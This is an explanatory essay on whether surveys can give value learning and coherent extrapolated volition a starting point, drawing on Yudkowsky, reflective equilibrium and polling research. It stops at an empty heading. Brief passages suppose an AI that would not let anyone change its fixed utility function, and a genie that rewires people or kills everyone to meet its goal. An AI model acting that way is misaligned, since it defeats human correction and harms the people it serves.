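# Surveys as a starting point for specifying what people want in value learning

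## Extrapolated volition and the proposal to begin by asking people

In value learning, an AI system infers what people want from evidence, instead of having its programmers write it down. The evidence may be what people do, what they say, or examples that someone has labelled good and bad. Under some proposals, an advanced AI would go further and act on people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought for longer and were more the people they wish to be. The best-known proposal is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under CEV, an AI would act on whatever humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on.

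Extrapolation needs an initial specification, a first description of what people want, which later steps then correct. Surveys and interviews are an obvious candidate for supplying one because they are the ordinary way of finding out what large numbers of people want. However, they also record many hasty and mistaken opinions, which CEV is an attempt to correct.

### Why not write the values down

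Soares argues in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, but that its formal specification might fit the human intention badly. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI trained to make people smile might end up with a goal best satisfied by covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, calls coding values directly very challenging, with a constant risk that mistakes do serious harm. He describes an alternative in which an agent learns its values during development, a bit as children do.

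A longer list of rules might look like the remedy. Yudkowsky's argument against it needs a little notation. A utility function is a rule that gives every outcome x a number, higher for better. Suppose that what people want is a sum of many parts, one for each human drive:

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + U₃(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

The number 245 is arbitrary, though he does think that human psychology has hundreds of drives. Suppose the programmers write ten commandments, and that these somehow give the machine rough copies of the first ten parts, V₁ to V₁₀. V₁ will depart from U₁ in places, but the bigger problem is that U₁₁ to U₂₄₅ are missing altogether. A machine that maximises V₁ + … + V₁₀ will give up any amount of them for a small gain on the parts it has. To keep everyone from harm, it might take away their liberty. He admits that the formalism is slightly wrong, since human minds do not run on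 utility functions. He also doubts that the commandments would produce even these rough copies. Moral statements work on people because speaker and listener share an emotional makeup, which a machine built from scratch lacks.

Compiling the list patiently doesn't help much either. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things good in themselves, which has well over 25 items and is still incomplete. It also describes a thought experiment in which the ancient Greeks build a superintelligence and program in their own values. They tell it to pursue glorious death in battle, and their descendants are bound by that goal.

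The forum post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* repeats the common view that leaving even a relatively small part of human values off the list is likely to be a disaster. This claim is about a system powerful enough to pursue its goals to the extreme, and it is weaker for less powerful systems.

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, formalised the alternative. According to the summary in LessWrong's *value learning*, he wanted to avoid simple reinforcement learning because the reward signal that the system maximises can diverge from what it stands for. Dewey's agent has a pool of possible utility functions and gives each one a probability based on its interactions so far. It values an outcome by averaging the functions' scores, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the pool has two functions, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. An outcome that scores 10 on the first and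 0 on the second is worth 7, so the agent prefers it to an outcome that scores 6 on both. If new evidence moves the probabilities to 0.5 each, the first outcome is worth only 5 and the agent prefers the second. The agent's choices therefore depend heavily on what it takes as evidence about people and how good that evidence is.

Behaviour is one source of evidence about what people value, but it doesn't reveal everything. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of its own author, who values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to run away from one. A system would have to predict this preference from other information, and human values seem complex enough to make such predictions hard. A questionnaire could ask about scorpions directly, but someone would have to think of the question first, and nobody could write one for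 every outcome that matters.

A system that only imitated people would at best do as well as they do. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the larger aim of learning a utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a capable system could make the world better for people than they could themselves. To do this, the system has to separate what people care about from what they ask for by mistake.

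### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces that separation with an example in which one of two boxes, A and B, contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The person he asks knows that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B.

Giving Fred box A, as he requested, does not seem like help, and Yudkowsky describes the problem in four ways. Fred will be disappointed, and would have been happier with box B. He will predictably wish later that he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and named box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B. In this simple case, all four descriptions favor box B. People constantly act on what others want rather than on exactly what they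 ask for. In Arbital's version, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade, so the other person brings lemonade.

In a harder version of the story, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and he is asked what the code of a safe AI should look like. He would need years of education before he could answer, and the code he wrote would depend on the course his life took. Today's Fred might not recognise any of the people he could become. Yet he already has some relevant wishes. He would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips, even though he may not know what a solar system or a paperclip is.

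Getting from Fred as he is to Fred's volition takes a procedure, which Yudkowsky calls a "dynamic" (the first one to run is the "initial dynamic"). A dynamic takes in knowledge about Fred, which might be a full readout of his brain or only an approximate model of his mind, and facts Fred doesn't know, such as where the diamond is. It then estimates what Fred would want. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the name guarantees nothing, since one could also give it to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

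CEV applies such a procedure to everyone, under a set of conditions that he states "in poetic terms" and then explains one at a time. The first four describe how to change the people in the model:

- *Knew more.* This is the case of the boxes. Give Fred the missing fact and he asks for box B.
- *Thought faster.* Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought the same person would see, and prefer, a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.
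- *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. A look inside his mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.
- *Had grown up farther together.* People change through dealing with one another, so the model has to include those dealings. It should not extrapolate the person someone would become alone in a padded cell.

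Under the other conditions, the AI should leave options open where the extrapolations diverge and humanity's future choices are not yet predictable. When wishes conflict, it should weigh how strong and clear they are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. People's own views about which of their desires ought to count should govern the extrapolation itself, even if that means replacing the whole procedure with another.

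Arbital's later account reduces the individual part of extrapolation to three directions of change: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and better self-knowledge with somewhat more self-control. A commenter under *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* points out that the extrapolated self is asked what the present self should want, not what the extrapolated self would now like to have. These can differ, since someone can recommend a film without wanting to see it again.

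Arbital describes CEV as far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at advanced AI and suggests that people might agree in advance to try it second.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three measures for judging how far one can extrapolate Fred's volition before the result stops being about Fred. He calls them ad hoc and expects to replace them.

Spread is unpredictability in the extrapolated volition. There is spread if a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can work out in advance, but not if they will predictably want one or predictably not want one. Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone is muddled about bananas if they would not want a banana once they got it but would complain indignantly if they didn't get it.

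Distance is the measure that matters most for surveys. It describes how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, the person would readily agree on hearing the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At medium distance, they would agree only after long education and argument, and the conclusion would then look obvious. At long distance, the present person finds the result incomprehensible. Zero distance, which Yudkowsky calls "ground zero", is the person's actual decision.

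The machine would use these measures to decide when to hold back. If spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess. Distance should count more heavily against commands than against warnings. Suppose that humanity's remote future selves have an 80% chance of prizing cheesecake for reasons that no one alive could follow. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Yudkowsky demoted these rules of influence to optional extras before he finished the essay, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. When one person acts on another's extrapolated volition, he would permit only short distances. If Fred has heard the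 argument and still disagrees, a friend should let the matter drop, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests.

On this scale, a survey answer is at or near ground zero. For example, a pollster who asked Fred would have recorded "box A".

### An exchange on LessWrong

LessWrong is a discussion forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. In one thread there, a computer scientist about to begin a doctorate asked which areas of AI research were worth entering, given the worry that general progress might bring a dangerous system closer. The student had worked mostly on narrow problems in computational linguistics, and had planned to spend the doctorate on extracting knowledge from the internet. One commenter suggested that CEV might suit. On this commenter's understanding, offered with a warning that it might be completely mistaken, finding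 humanity's CEV is essentially a problem of knowledge extraction, and the work would go in three steps:

1. Interview a broad sample of humanity about their opinions.
2. Build one or more theories that explain the opinions.
3. Try to persuade the people to sign off on that interpretation of what they believe.

The cycle might have to run more than once. The commenter thought that adapting existing interactive methods of knowledge extraction to ethics and aesthetics would easily be enough work for a doctorate. A related task, in the commenter's view, was to build models of ethical opinion that do not depend much on the respondents' language.

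The student doubted the proposal because the pooled opinions of six billion people would contain a good deal that the student found repellent. Extrapolation was supposed to correct for that, but the student thought this made extrapolation the main problem and interviewing a minor one. The student guessed that two random people from different cultures differ much less from each other than either does from their own extrapolated self, so asking everybody seemed a bit futile. The commenter answered mainly on other grounds, saying that asking matters first as a way of gaining people's consent.

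The student's guess has no data behind it, and its implications are less clear than they seem. If everyone's extrapolation ends in much the same place, differences between respondents hardly matter, and a rough survey would do. If small initial differences grow during extrapolation, the survey matters a lot. Either could be true, however far extrapolation takes people from their current views.

Another participant said more bluntly that interviewing people is decidedly not the way to extrapolate volition coherently. When someone asked for a better idea, the critic offhandedly suggested the analysis of brain scans and well-designed markets.

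The first commenter conceded that interviews are certainly not a way to extrapolate, but maintained that they may be a reasonable way to find a starting point for the extrapolation. The commenter added that extrapolating is definitely not the same as deriving people's values from first principles, which would mean reasoning from a few general premises without consulting people's opinions.

The critic agreed with that last remark, listing derivation from first principles among various things that could be even worse than opinion polls. Another was random selection from a set of "constructible volition functions". The critic did not define the phrase, but a natural reading is that a volition function is a rule that turns facts about people into a ranking of outcomes, and that it is constructible if somebody could build it. The critic recommended neither option and did not say outright that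 polls are a reasonable starting point.

The critic was right on the first point, as the scale of distance shows. The third step of the interviewing plan is to ask people to approve an account of what they already believe. They will approve it only if they readily agree when they hear it, which is the definition of short distance. A conclusion that took years of education to appreciate would fail this test even if it were correct. So the plan as described stops at short distance by design, whereas CEV is meant to continue at least to medium distance.

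The smaller claim is easier to defend. Yudkowsky compares extrapolation to climbing a mountain, and insists that the climb start from "the foothills of your current self". Interviews are one way to learn about that current self. The second step helps too, because a theory that explains Fred's answers contains more information than the answers alone. A pollster who asked only which box Fred wanted would learn "box A", but an interviewer who asked why would learn about the diamond, which is what an extrapolation needs. Yudkowsky had in mind something much richer than a poll or an interview. When a reader asked whether CEV would treat the volitions of present and past humans as a data set and look for trends to extend, he replied that he was thinking of a model of each individual mind, as detailed as the extrapolation required.

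The thread ends there, and no one had said whether a survey would be good enough. No participant proposed a standard of accuracy, or a way to tell how much of a survey's error the later steps would correct. The answer depends partly on what the survey is for. For a limited set of emergency measures, on which most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree, Yudkowsky thought that the extrapolation need not be very detailed. He even allowed that people today, guessing from crude models and very little information, might get some aspects right. He made no such allowance for the finer choices about humanity's future. The answer also depends on the alternatives, as the critic's last message suggests. A survey could be a poor starting point and still be better than a derivation from principles or a random draw, though it could be worse than brain scans or markets, if anyone can make those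 work.

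## A starting point compared with a derivation from principles

In a derivation from principles, someone works out what follows from a few general premises, which stay fixed throughout. If one premise is wrong, every conclusion that depends on it loses its support. Some of those conclusions may still be true by luck, but the derivation offers no way to tell which, because its only test is whether a conclusion follows from the premises.

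With a starting point, later steps can change what they began from. Call the first description of what people want S₀, and call the procedure that revises it R. Then

S₁ = R(S₀), S₂ = R(S₁), S₃ = R(S₂), …

and the process stops when it reaches some S that R leaves alone, so that R(S) = S. In the story of the two boxes, S₀ contains two facts about Fred: he wants the diamond, and he is asking for box A. R checks requests against the facts. After one round the request has become box B, and further rounds change nothing. The final S need not look much like S₀, and an error in S₀ does lasting harm only if R fails to correct it or if it leads R astray somewhere else.

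### One question worked both ways

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) borrow an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. You have promised to meet a friend for lunch, but on the way you pass a car crash, and the victim will die unless you give first aid. Should you stop?

A derivation might start from the premise that you must never break a promise. Stopping would break a promise, so you must not stop. The logic is valid, so anyone who treats the premise as fixed has to accept the conclusion.

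Someone who uses the same rule as a starting point would compare it with their other opinions, including the opinion that people ought to save a life when they easily can. The two conflict in this case, so at least one has to change. Most people would presumably revise the rule about promises to allow for emergencies. They may have to revise it again when they consider new cases, such as whether a friend's flat tyre counts as an emergency.

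A defender of derivation could say that they too would drop the principle once they saw what it implied, as nearly everyone would. They would then be counting their judgement about the crash victim as evidence against the principle, and so using the principle as a starting point.

So whether something is a starting point depends on whether later steps may revise it, not on where it came from. A programmer could put a philosopher's principles into S₀ and let R revise them. A programmer could also treat the results of a poll as final, and that system would have the weakness of a derivation, with the public's opinions as its premises. The LessWrong commenter who contrasted interviews with first principles was therefore drawing two distinctions at once, one about whose opinions go in and the other about whether those opinions can later be removed.

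### The case against a short list of principles

A fixed premise does more harm when the agent acting on it is more powerful. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate this with a "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as it is told. The genie will return in fifty years to collect a consistent set of moral principles, which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If nobody has a set ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory anyone states to it.

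Suppose the genie receives hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that one ought to bring about as much pleasure as possible. It fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each running the most pleasurable experience in an endless loop. If told to minimise suffering instead, it kills everyone painlessly, because that is the surest way to end human suffering. Telling it to satisfy people's desires could also go wrong, even though that goal refers to what people want. A person's desires often conflict with each other and with other people's, so the genie might find it easier to rewire everybody to want nothing except to lie on the ground. A genie with the fixed goal of making survey answers come true could likewise change the people who answer.

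These thought experiments are meant to prompt a reaction, and Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that they cannot show that every moral theory would fail. They leave many theories unexamined, including rule utilitarianism, virtue theories and contractarian theories. They are also wary of the opposite approach, in which a machine learns general principles from particular cases. They retell a story in which an army trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The army had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty forest on a cloudy one, and the network had learned to detect shadows. Survey answers are also particular cases, so a machine that generalised from them could go wrong in a similar way.

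Yudkowsky argues that a list of ten commandments captures at most ten of the hundreds of parts of human motivation. The same argument applies to any closed list, whatever its origin, so a ten-question survey leaves out just as much. A survey has an advantage over a derivation from principles only if it is followed by a search for the missing parts, which a derivation does not include.

Yudkowsky also objects that people who offer "Four Great Moral Principles" for AI never ask what would happen if they had got the principles wrong. They may not be the wisest members of the species, and even the wisest might fail, or humanity might outgrow their philosophy in a few million years. The principles would then be hard to change, because a machine that maximises a fixed utility function will not let anyone tamper with the function. Yudkowsky expected that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights himself,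 he would get at least three wrong. Even someone with a 95% chance of getting each one correct, independently of the others, would have only about a 60% chance of getting all ten correct.

### The data and the procedure

Extrapolation can't begin until both S₀ and R exist, and people call both of them the start. S₀ is the initial specification (the data), and the first version of R is the initial dynamic (the procedure). Programmers could have a superb model of Fred's mind but no sensible way to extrapolate it, or a sensible method but almost no knowledge of Fred.

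Yudkowsky's remark that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum" is about the procedure. To ask what humanity wants, programmers need an initial dynamic that is well defined as engineering and works well enough to answer extremely complex questions. They should try to make it perfect, but they can succeed without doing so, because a satisfactory dynamic could work out what an optimal one would be. He imagines them tinkering with it for years, after which the dynamic makes obvious improvements to itself before attempting a complete rewrite. He compares this to building an AI just smart enough to improve its own code. The rewrite might keep nothing of the original, and humanity could turn out to want a system that doesn't extrapolate anyone's volition.

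Yudkowsky rejects a design that simply gives each individual their own extrapolated wish, because he holds that a satisfactory dynamic must not begin with irreversible steps. A collective procedure could later decide to hand everything over to individuals, but separate individual volitions would have no way to redesign the rules under which they interact. The programmers would have to get those rules right on the first try, including the rule about who counts as an individual. A collective procedure could begin with the humans now alive and let them decide in the next round whether to include chimpanzees.

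Mistakes in the procedure are harder to correct than mistakes in the data. If the data have Fred mistakenly asking for box A, a procedure that checks the boxes will correct the mistake, but one that never checks them will return box A every time it runs. It also will not detect this flaw unless another part of it searches for flaws. To that extent, the initial dynamic resembles the premises of a derivation. Yudkowsky also allows that different satisfactory dynamics might reach different endpoints.

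A survey can supply a rough version of S₀. Yudkowsky would accept an approximate model of Fred's mind in place of a full brain readout, and a record of what Fred told an interviewer is a very approximate one.

It is less clear that a survey can supply R. An interviewer could ask people how they want to be extrapolated, for example whether the views they would hold after ten years of study should override the ones they hold now, or whether their hatreds should count. The answers would matter for CEV, since it is meant to extrapolate people as they wish to be extrapolated.

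However, somebody has to turn the answers into steps a machine can carry out. Suppose Fred says he wants his wiser self to decide. The procedure now needs a definition of "wiser", and it can't use the one a wiser Fred would give, because it can't yet identify that Fred. Yudkowsky makes this point with an invented word, "flongy": nobody can settle what it means by consulting a flongier version of themselves, because picking out that version already requires the meaning. The procedure can instead define wisdom in rounds, working out how Fred would define it if he knew more and thought faster, then using the improved definition in the next round. But "knew more" and "thought faster" must already be defined for the machine. If the interviewer asks Fred what he meant, he will produce another sentence that needs interpreting. At some point the programmers have to stop asking and write a procedure.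 Yudkowsky accepts this even for an AI that takes its values from the whole of humanity: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

### Prejudice and the case for principles

An accurate poll can record people's prejudices. Yudkowsky observed in 2004 that many people could still remember when black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus. He also imagined showing the America of 2000 to the Americans of 1800. Some would be horrified that federal law had settled whether black people were people, because they thought the white voters of each state should decide. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. A survey of voters in 1800 would probably have put these views into S₀ with the support of a large majority. Someone who reasoned from the premise that all human beings have equal moral standing would have rejected these views, however popular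 they were.

Extrapolation might not remove the problem. Yudkowsky considers a case where only 20% of humanity cares about fairness even after extrapolation. The other 80% might then approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create innocent sentient beings and torture them, because the rule wouldn't hurt their own interests. He calls majorities of this kind a real possibility under CEV. A fixed principle against torture, included from the start, would exclude that rule.

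A reader named Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky that this made him very uncomfortable. Yudkowsky replied that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from the people who perceive it, because the right is not written down anywhere else the AI could look. He said that if the programmers wrote in a bill of rights, they would be taking over the world. The most he would allow was a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can switch the machine off. He admitted that if a right really is inalienable, the majority will later say it should never have depended on a vote. His reply is reasonable about who has the authority to decide, but it does little to protect the possible victims.

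Principles protect people only if someone picks the right ones. A slaveholder in 1800 could have started from the sanctity of property and reasoned just as validly as an abolitionist who started from equality. Neither logic nor the facts can settle which premise is right. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to justify them by appeal to human judgement. If so, a derivation relies on the same kind of evidence as a survey, but from far fewer people.

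A survey can also ask about general principles. The political philosopher John Rawls pointed out that people hold moral judgements at every level of generality, from opinions about a single situation to first principles. An interviewer in the 1950s could have asked both whether all human beings have equal standing and whether bus seating should be segregated by race. If a respondent said yes to both, the later steps could have addressed the contradiction.

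### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) contains the best-known philosophical account of how to reason from a start that one may later revise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Collect your considered judgements. These are the ones you made when you were reasonably well informed, were not frightened or upset, and had nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls would also drop judgements in which you have little confidence.
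2. Look for general principles that would fit these judgements, explain them and extend to new cases.
3. Where a principle and a judgement disagree, change one of them.
4. Continue until they agree.

Rawls was convinced that racial discrimination and religious intolerance are wrong, and he expected a theory of justice to fit those convictions. Yet he called even these "provisional fixed points", which argument could in principle change. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Norman Daniels describes the process as ending when one is no longer inclined to revise any of the parts. In the notation above, this is R(S) = S.

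Philosophers disagree about how far reflective equilibrium may take a person from their initial judgements. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that match those judgements and makes only minor corrections. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Catherine Elgin gives initial judgements a presumption in their favor, but Michael DePaul does not, so on his view a person might end up converted to the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche. On Yudkowsky's scale, narrow equilibrium would usually stay at short distance, and such a conversion would be at least medium. Nobody could complete the wide version in full, because it would cover every plausible principle and every argument for it. Rawls settled for comparing his theory with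 a few familiar rivals.

Muehlhauser and Helm describe value extrapolation in much the same terms. A person's preferences shape their policies about which preferences to have, and those policies reshape the preferences, until the two fit together. Muehlhauser and Helm think this has an advantage over fixed theories because it leaves room for moral progress after the AI's goals are written.

Rawls's method only partly matches CEV. In his method people adjust their own views, and a principle has no influence until they accept it, whereas in CEV a machine predicts the adjustments. Rawls also doesn't say whether the judgement or the principle should change when the two conflict. A person can simply decide, but a programmer would need to write a rule. The method therefore explains how a starting point can be open to revision, but it doesn't supply the R that an AI would run.

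Some philosophers have already used other people's answers in the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Julian Savulescu and colleagues, who draw on survey data, and Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit, who studied social disadvantage. Wolff and de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services for them, then revised their theory in response. Alice Baderin would use only the public's judgements about cases, since many people have no general moral theory or hold conflicting principles. She thinks these judgements are a better test than a philosopher's own, which the philosopher's principles may already have shaped. In her version the philosopher does all the revising, and the people who supply the judgements never adjust them. A survey for value learning would divide the work in the same way, with a machine doing the revising instead of a philosopher.

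### Poor judgements made coherent

Richard Brandt objected that nobody has given a reason to think that a person's stronger initial moral beliefs are more credible. If they aren't, making the beliefs fit together produces only a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath point out that Rawls's conditions restrict only how someone judges, not what they conclude. A calm, informed and disinterested person could be confident that morality requires killing people at random, and this belief would qualify as a considered judgement.

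Peter Singer doubts some moral judgements because of where they come from. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, but would not push a large person off a footbridge to stop it. Brain scans show more activity in areas associated with emotion when people consider cases like the footbridge. Singer suggests that people recoil from pushing because killing at close quarters was possible throughout human evolution, whereas trolleys are recent. He thinks it doesn't matter morally how old a way of killing is, and concludes that such reactions should not have a central place in moral theory.

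Thomas Scanlon replies that the justification comes from the process, which includes learning more about one's judgements and changing them. Folke Tersman adds that anyone convinced by Singer's explanation can use it within the method, either to exclude the suspect judgements at the start or to revise them later. Defenders of wide equilibrium mostly oppose filtering judgements by content in advance, because whoever designed the filter would need moral criteria that the process has not yet examined. In a 2017 chapter, Knight compares the believer in random killing to a scientist unshakeably committed to creationism. The scientist may follow every procedure and still produce unreasonable findings, and people don't usually blame science for that.

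These replies work well against a prejudice that conflicts with something else the person believes. Suppose that a respondent in the 1950s approved of segregated buses because he thought that black passengers spread disease. Better information would remove his reason, and a general belief in equality might then lead him to reject segregation. Another respondent might value racial hierarchy for its own sake and hold no belief that counts against it, so R would have nothing to correct. Knight's comparison fairly defends the method's reputation, but an AI that acted on the second respondent's equilibrium would still do the same harm.

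Daniels proposed an independence constraint to guard against one way a prejudice can appear to have support. The constraint requires a background theory to rest on something other than the judgements that already support the principle. Someone might start with the conviction that a certain group should not vote, infer that its members must be incompetent, and then cite their incompetence as a reason to deny them the vote. The claim of incompetence would violate the constraint because it rests on the conviction it is meant to support, so an R that applied the constraint would give the claim no weight.

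Reflection may also correct less than one would hope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of the cases changed professional philosophers' moral judgements, and neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect. This is a reason to doubt that thinking for longer will remove every error in S₀, or that philosophers who derive values from principles begin with much more reliable judgements than the public's.

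### Whether poll answers are considered judgements

Raw poll answers mostly don't meet Rawls's conditions. Pollsters usually record an opinion whether or not the respondent knows the relevant facts. Some respondents are tired, angry or frightened by the week's news, and might answer differently a month later. A hesitant yes counts the same as a firm one unless the questionnaire asks how sure the respondent is.

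The condition about having nothing to gain is hard to meet in value learning. Most respondents to an ordinary poll have little at stake because their answers change almost nothing. If a powerful AI were going to act on the results, everyone would have a great deal at stake, and those who understood this would have a reason to exaggerate. Answers therefore become less like considered judgements as a survey's influence grows.

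A survey designer could include factual questions, ask respondents how confident they are, and describe cases in which they have no personal stake. An interviewer can also supply missing facts and give people time to change their minds. The designer would then know which answers come closest to Rawls's standard and could discard the rest.

Philosophers disagree about whether to discard such judgements. David Lewis thought that all of a person's opinions belong in the process, and *Reflective equilibrium is enough* also rejects the need to select considered judgements in advance. Joseph Raz objects to the test of confidence because weakly held judgements will probably give way to stronger ones during reflection anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person with far-right commitments who is faintly drawn to equality and liberty. If that person starts with only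 their confident judgements, they lose the ones that might have corrected the rest.

The right amount of filtering depends on R. If R does little more than resolve contradictions, most of the answers it receives will remain in the result, so strict selection is worth losing some of them. If R can supply missing facts and follow long arguments, it is better to keep every answer and record how informed and confident the respondent was. Fred's request for box A was not well informed, but discarding his interview for that reason would also discard his statement that he wanted the diamond.

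## What a survey answer records

*Why Policymakers Should Ignore Public Opinion Polls* (Weissberg, 2001) describes two imaginary people who are asked in a poll whether the federal government should spend more or less on health care. Washington spent $336.6 billion on it in 1996, but the pollster doesn't tell them this. Ms. A, who worries constantly about her health, thinks the figure is only $100 billion and would like to triple it, so she says "increase". Mr. B, who worries about taxes, thinks it is $1 trillion and would like to halve it, so he says "reduce". If each got the sum they had in mind, Ms. A would cut spending to $300 billion and Mr. B would raise it to $500 billion.

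Ms. A's mistake resembles Fred's request for box A. Her case also separates four things that people loosely call "what she wants":

- Her *answer* is the word "increase", which she gave to one question on one occasion.
- Her *attitude* is a general leaning in favour of public spending on health. It would also affect her answer to a question about hospitals.
- Her *preference* is a ranking of particular options. She puts $300 billion above $100 billion.
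- Her *value* is whatever makes her rank them that way, perhaps a wish to be sure of treatment if she falls ill.

An interviewer observes only the answer and has to infer the rest. Even Ms. A's preference is less clear than it looks. If someone told her the true figure, she might be content with $300 billion. She might instead ask to triple spending again, to about a trillion dollars, because "three times as much" was all she had in mind. Or she might never have thought about amounts before the pollster called.

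### Answers that change between interviews

If people had settled opinions, they would mostly give the same answer twice. Converse tested this in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) with a panel of American adults. Interviewers asked them the same policy questions up to three times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin. Party loyalty was far more stable. Among the policy questions, answers were most stable on school desegregation and jobs, and least stable on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electricity.

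The pattern of the changes suggested an explanation. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their first answers would have predicted their third answers less well than their second answers did. In fact both predicted the third about equally well. Converse concluded that the public contained two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answered at random. Let s be the share with fixed opinions. The share who take the same side twice is then

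s + (1 − s)/2

For this to equal 13/20, s must be 0.3, so on this model only about 30% of the public has a real opinion on a typical issue. On the question about government and private business, where the model fitted almost perfectly, Converse put the share below 20%. Someone who answers at random has a one in four chance of taking the same side three times in a row. If 20% of people have a fixed opinion, a quarter of the other 80%, or another 20% of the public, will look just as consistent by chance.

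Badly written questions might also produce unstable answers. Converse tested this by looking at people who had raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview. Their answers to the same questions were much steadier, almost as steady as party loyalty, so the wording seems to have worked for people who cared about the subject. He found that different people cared about different subjects, and that few had firm opinions on everything. Later analysts were less pessimistic. They fitted models in which most people have a steady attitude that the question measures imprecisely, which explain the unstable answers with much less random answering.

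John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) took a position between these in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*. They proposed that people hold a mixture of considerations, many of them conflicting, and answer according to the few that come to mind. When interviewers asked people what they had been thinking about, many mentioned points on both sides, and those people tended to give less stable answers.

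Suppose Ms. A has ten considerations about health spending, six for an increase and four against. Each time a pollster calls, three of them come to mind at random and she goes with the majority. She will say "increase" two times in three, and will give the same answer in two interviews only 56% of the time. That is less consistent than Converse's average respondent, although she has plenty of thoughts about health spending and they lean one way.

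The two accounts have different implications for a designer building an initial specification. If a respondent is answering at random, the answer carries no information and the designer should discard it. If the respondent is drawing on a few of many considerations, the answer is a small sample of those considerations, and asking more questions will improve the sample. Asking for reasons helps the designer tell the two cases apart, since a person with no opinion will have little to say.

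### Wording, framing and constructed preferences

Answers also change with the wording of the question. In an experiment that Donald Rugg reported in 1941, 62% of Americans said that the United States should not allow public speeches against democracy. When he asked a similar group whether it should forbid such speeches, only 46% said yes.

The order of questions also affects the answers. In 1948, pollsters asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. About 37% agreed when this question came first, and 73% agreed when it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should do the same for American reporters. Neither figure is clearly the true one. The question about the Soviet Union seems to have reminded people that they believed in treating both sides alike, so their answers about communist reporters may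 have been more considered, even though the pollsters had influenced them.

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) described the same options in two ways. They asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. The other group was told that 400 people would die under the certain programme, and only 22% chose it. Anyone with a fixed ranking of the outcomes would have chosen the same programme under either description.

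The psychologist Paul Slovic concluded from results like these that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that how they are asked influences the result. In a 1971 experiment, he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people pairs of bets, in which one bet gave a good chance of a small win and the other a smaller chance of a large win. Of 173 participants, 127 put a higher price on the large-win bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Asking "which would you rather have?" and "what is it worth to you?" therefore produced opposite rankings for them.

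A survey can't record a ranking that people haven't formed yet. But people construct their preferences from more basic values, which may be more stable than the preferences themselves. Nobody in the disease experiment wanted more people to die. The students disagreed with each other, and presumably with themselves, about how much risk to take to prevent deaths. For an initial specification, it is fairly safe to infer from their answers that they prefer fewer deaths, but not to infer a precise attitude to risk.

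### Costs and trade-offs

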